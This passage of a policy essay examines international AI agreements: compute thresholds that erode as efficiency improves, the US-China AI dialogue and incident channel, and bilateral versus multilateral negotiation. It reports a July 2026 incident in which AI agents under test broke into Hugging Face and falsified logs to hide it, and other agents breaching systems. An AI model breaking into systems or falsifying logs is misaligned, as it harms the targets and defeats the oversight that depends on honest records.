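METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody could use them to confirm the 64-hour figure. A correction in March 2026 lowered METR's values for recent models by up to 20%. The tasks come mainly from software and related technical work. The trend may not last two more years, and being able to do tasks 64 times as long would not make a model 64 times as dangerous.

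Limits on computing power become outdated more slowly. Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, or nine in two years. If negotiators proposed a limit of 10^24 operations at the start of two-year talks, a training run at that limit would, by the end, produce a model that would have taken 9 × 10^24 operations at the start. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The limit would have ruled out both when the talks began, but by the end developers could legally build a more capable model. A single invention can have a similar effect. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by an estimated factor of 7.2.

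The draft's ban on research is meant to stop this erosion, but it would do nothing before the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues also let the parties change the thresholds during or after the negotiations, but if a change needs consensus, one government can keep an outdated number in force. Drafters could instead have the limit fall every year unless the parties agree to stop it, so that a single objection would keep the stricter rule in place. Or they could copy the Montreal Protocol, which lets two-thirds of the parties tighten limits on chemicals it already covers and binds the rest to the change.

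Governments would also argue about the starting number, because nobody knows how much computing power makes a model dangerous. The students who faced an uncertain threshold contributed too little even though they agreed on the aim. Expert forecasts may not narrow the dispute. Scher and colleagues cite median forecasts between 2028 and 2033 for AI that can automate AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel (2026) gave a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job, assuming it arrives before 2100. These are different milestones, but governments that disagree about whether to wait or hurry can each cite respectable experts.

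### The July attack and the calls to slow down

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal.

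Calls to slow development followed. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would too. Neither company could carry out the rest of the plan alone. A few days later, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down.

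The attack came before these proposals, but other events could also explain them. Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Companies were also reporting that AI did a growing share of their research, which is a reason to worry about the speed of AI development even if no agent escapes.

On November 22, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humanity could lose control of AI, and Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development. But Trump still opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The incidents had a clearer effect on what some company leaders asked for than on what the American government would sign.

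### The US–China dialogue after Shenzhen

On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and expected it to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* lists it as part of an eight-point package that also included tariff cuts on $30 billion of trade.

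*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in May to hold new talks on AI safety. Experts were also discussing AI-enabled cyberattacks as a shared concern before July, for example in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). The July attack therefore cannot have caused the decision to talk. It may have led the governments to add the incident channel or made the channel easier to defend at home, but confirming this would require an earlier agenda without the channel, or testimony from the negotiators.

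By the end of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, the US and China had agreed only in principle to explore a mechanism for reporting incidents, and its scope was unclear, The Straits Times reported. Bessent had been more definite on 10 November, when he said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel and that he expected them to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The next round was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, was still proposing that future talks cover developers' duties before release.

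The governments would also have to decide what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shut down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. Triolo added that each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. Even if OpenAI had reported promptly in July, it could not have named the culprit until a week after the attack ended.

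Disputes over who is to blame for past AI incidents could make a joint text harder to agree on. Frudd reports an interview in which Bessent attributed AI-based attacks to Chinese models, although OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. If the US and Chinese governments each insist on their own account of past incidents, an agreement on future warnings could fail for the same reason as the 2022 nuclear review.

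Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had also agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major operation should start without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

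Bessent gave his account on the day the CCW conference in Geneva was due to end. The month before, the United States had voted against opening negotiations there. The two positions are compatible because an understanding about "major" operations need not restrict a drone that chooses its own target, and because the leaders did not have to agree on a text with 126 other governments. But the leaders wrote nothing down, so either can later give a different account of what they agreed.

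### Two governments, a small group or everyone

The strongest argument for starting with the United States and China is that no agreement works without them and each can verify the other's compliance with its own intelligence services. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by both could bring in nearly all other states. The NPT gives this some support. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the main draft, and the General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

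Having fewer parties reduces the number of possible vetoes. If governments decide independently and each is 99% likely to accept, two would both accept 98% of the time, ten would all accept 90% of the time, and all 193 UN members would accept only 14% of the time. But leaving out 191 governments helps only if they were the likely objectors. If the United States and China each had a 60% chance of accepting, talks between them would succeed 36% of the time. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official cited by VOA, thinks the modest results of September may already be close to the most the relationship can support. A two-power agreement would also depend on that single relationship, so a crisis over Taiwan or a new American president could end it.

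A small group could include the United States, China, the governments that control chip production, and others with strong AI companies. It would cover the supply chain that the inspections depend on, and could survive poor relations between the United States and China more easily than a two-country agreement, without giving nearly 200 governments a veto. A group that starts small may still face vetoes, however. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, began with seven governments in the 1970s, including the United States and the Soviet Union, and now has 48. It still decides by consensus, and China is among the members that have kept India out.

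The main objection to a small group is that it lacks legitimacy. Its members would decide how many chips a university in Brazil or Nigeria may own and what research it may do, and could enforce those decisions with sanctions, though neither country would have a vote. The excluded governments might see the agreement as a way for rich countries to protect their lead. This is also a practical problem, because inspectors would need their help to find hidden chips, and a resentful government could offer developers a refuge. Supporters can reply that the race to build such systems also endangers people who have no say in it. They could weaken the objection by letting any state join on equal terms, publishing inspection results and sharing access to AI for permitted uses. Scher and colleagues propose such access as an incentive to join.

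The case for including every country is that a system built anywhere could threaten people everywhere. Every country would then have a stake in the rules, and any country outside them would be a possible refuge. Governments may also obey rules more readily if they helped to write them. China officially favours this approach. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that its foreign ministry called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" but wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that in 2025 Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, while the United States rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies. Universal talks would therefore begin with the United States, an indispensable party, opposed to the forum. They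 would probably also take the longest, leaving the most time for thresholds to become outdated.

Governments can make a different choice for each task. *International AI Institutions* reviews seven models for international bodies, including ones for building scientific consensus, enforcing restrictions and responding to emergencies. Two countries can warn each other about incidents without anyone else's consent, and a scientific panel can include all countries without giving any of them control over another's data centres. Limits on training are harder because the two powers must agree to them and everyone else must comply. Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects rivalry between states to constrain whatever institutions they create, even if they divide the work this way.

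If the two powers write the limits first, the other governments need time to change the draft before it is final. The superpowers' NPT draft of August 1967 had no article requiring nuclear states to pursue disarmament. Mexico and other non-nuclear states pressed for one, and it appeared in the draft of January 1968. The addition helped make an unequal treaty acceptable to most of the world, though India never joined. The parties have argued over the article's vague wording at their review conferences ever since.
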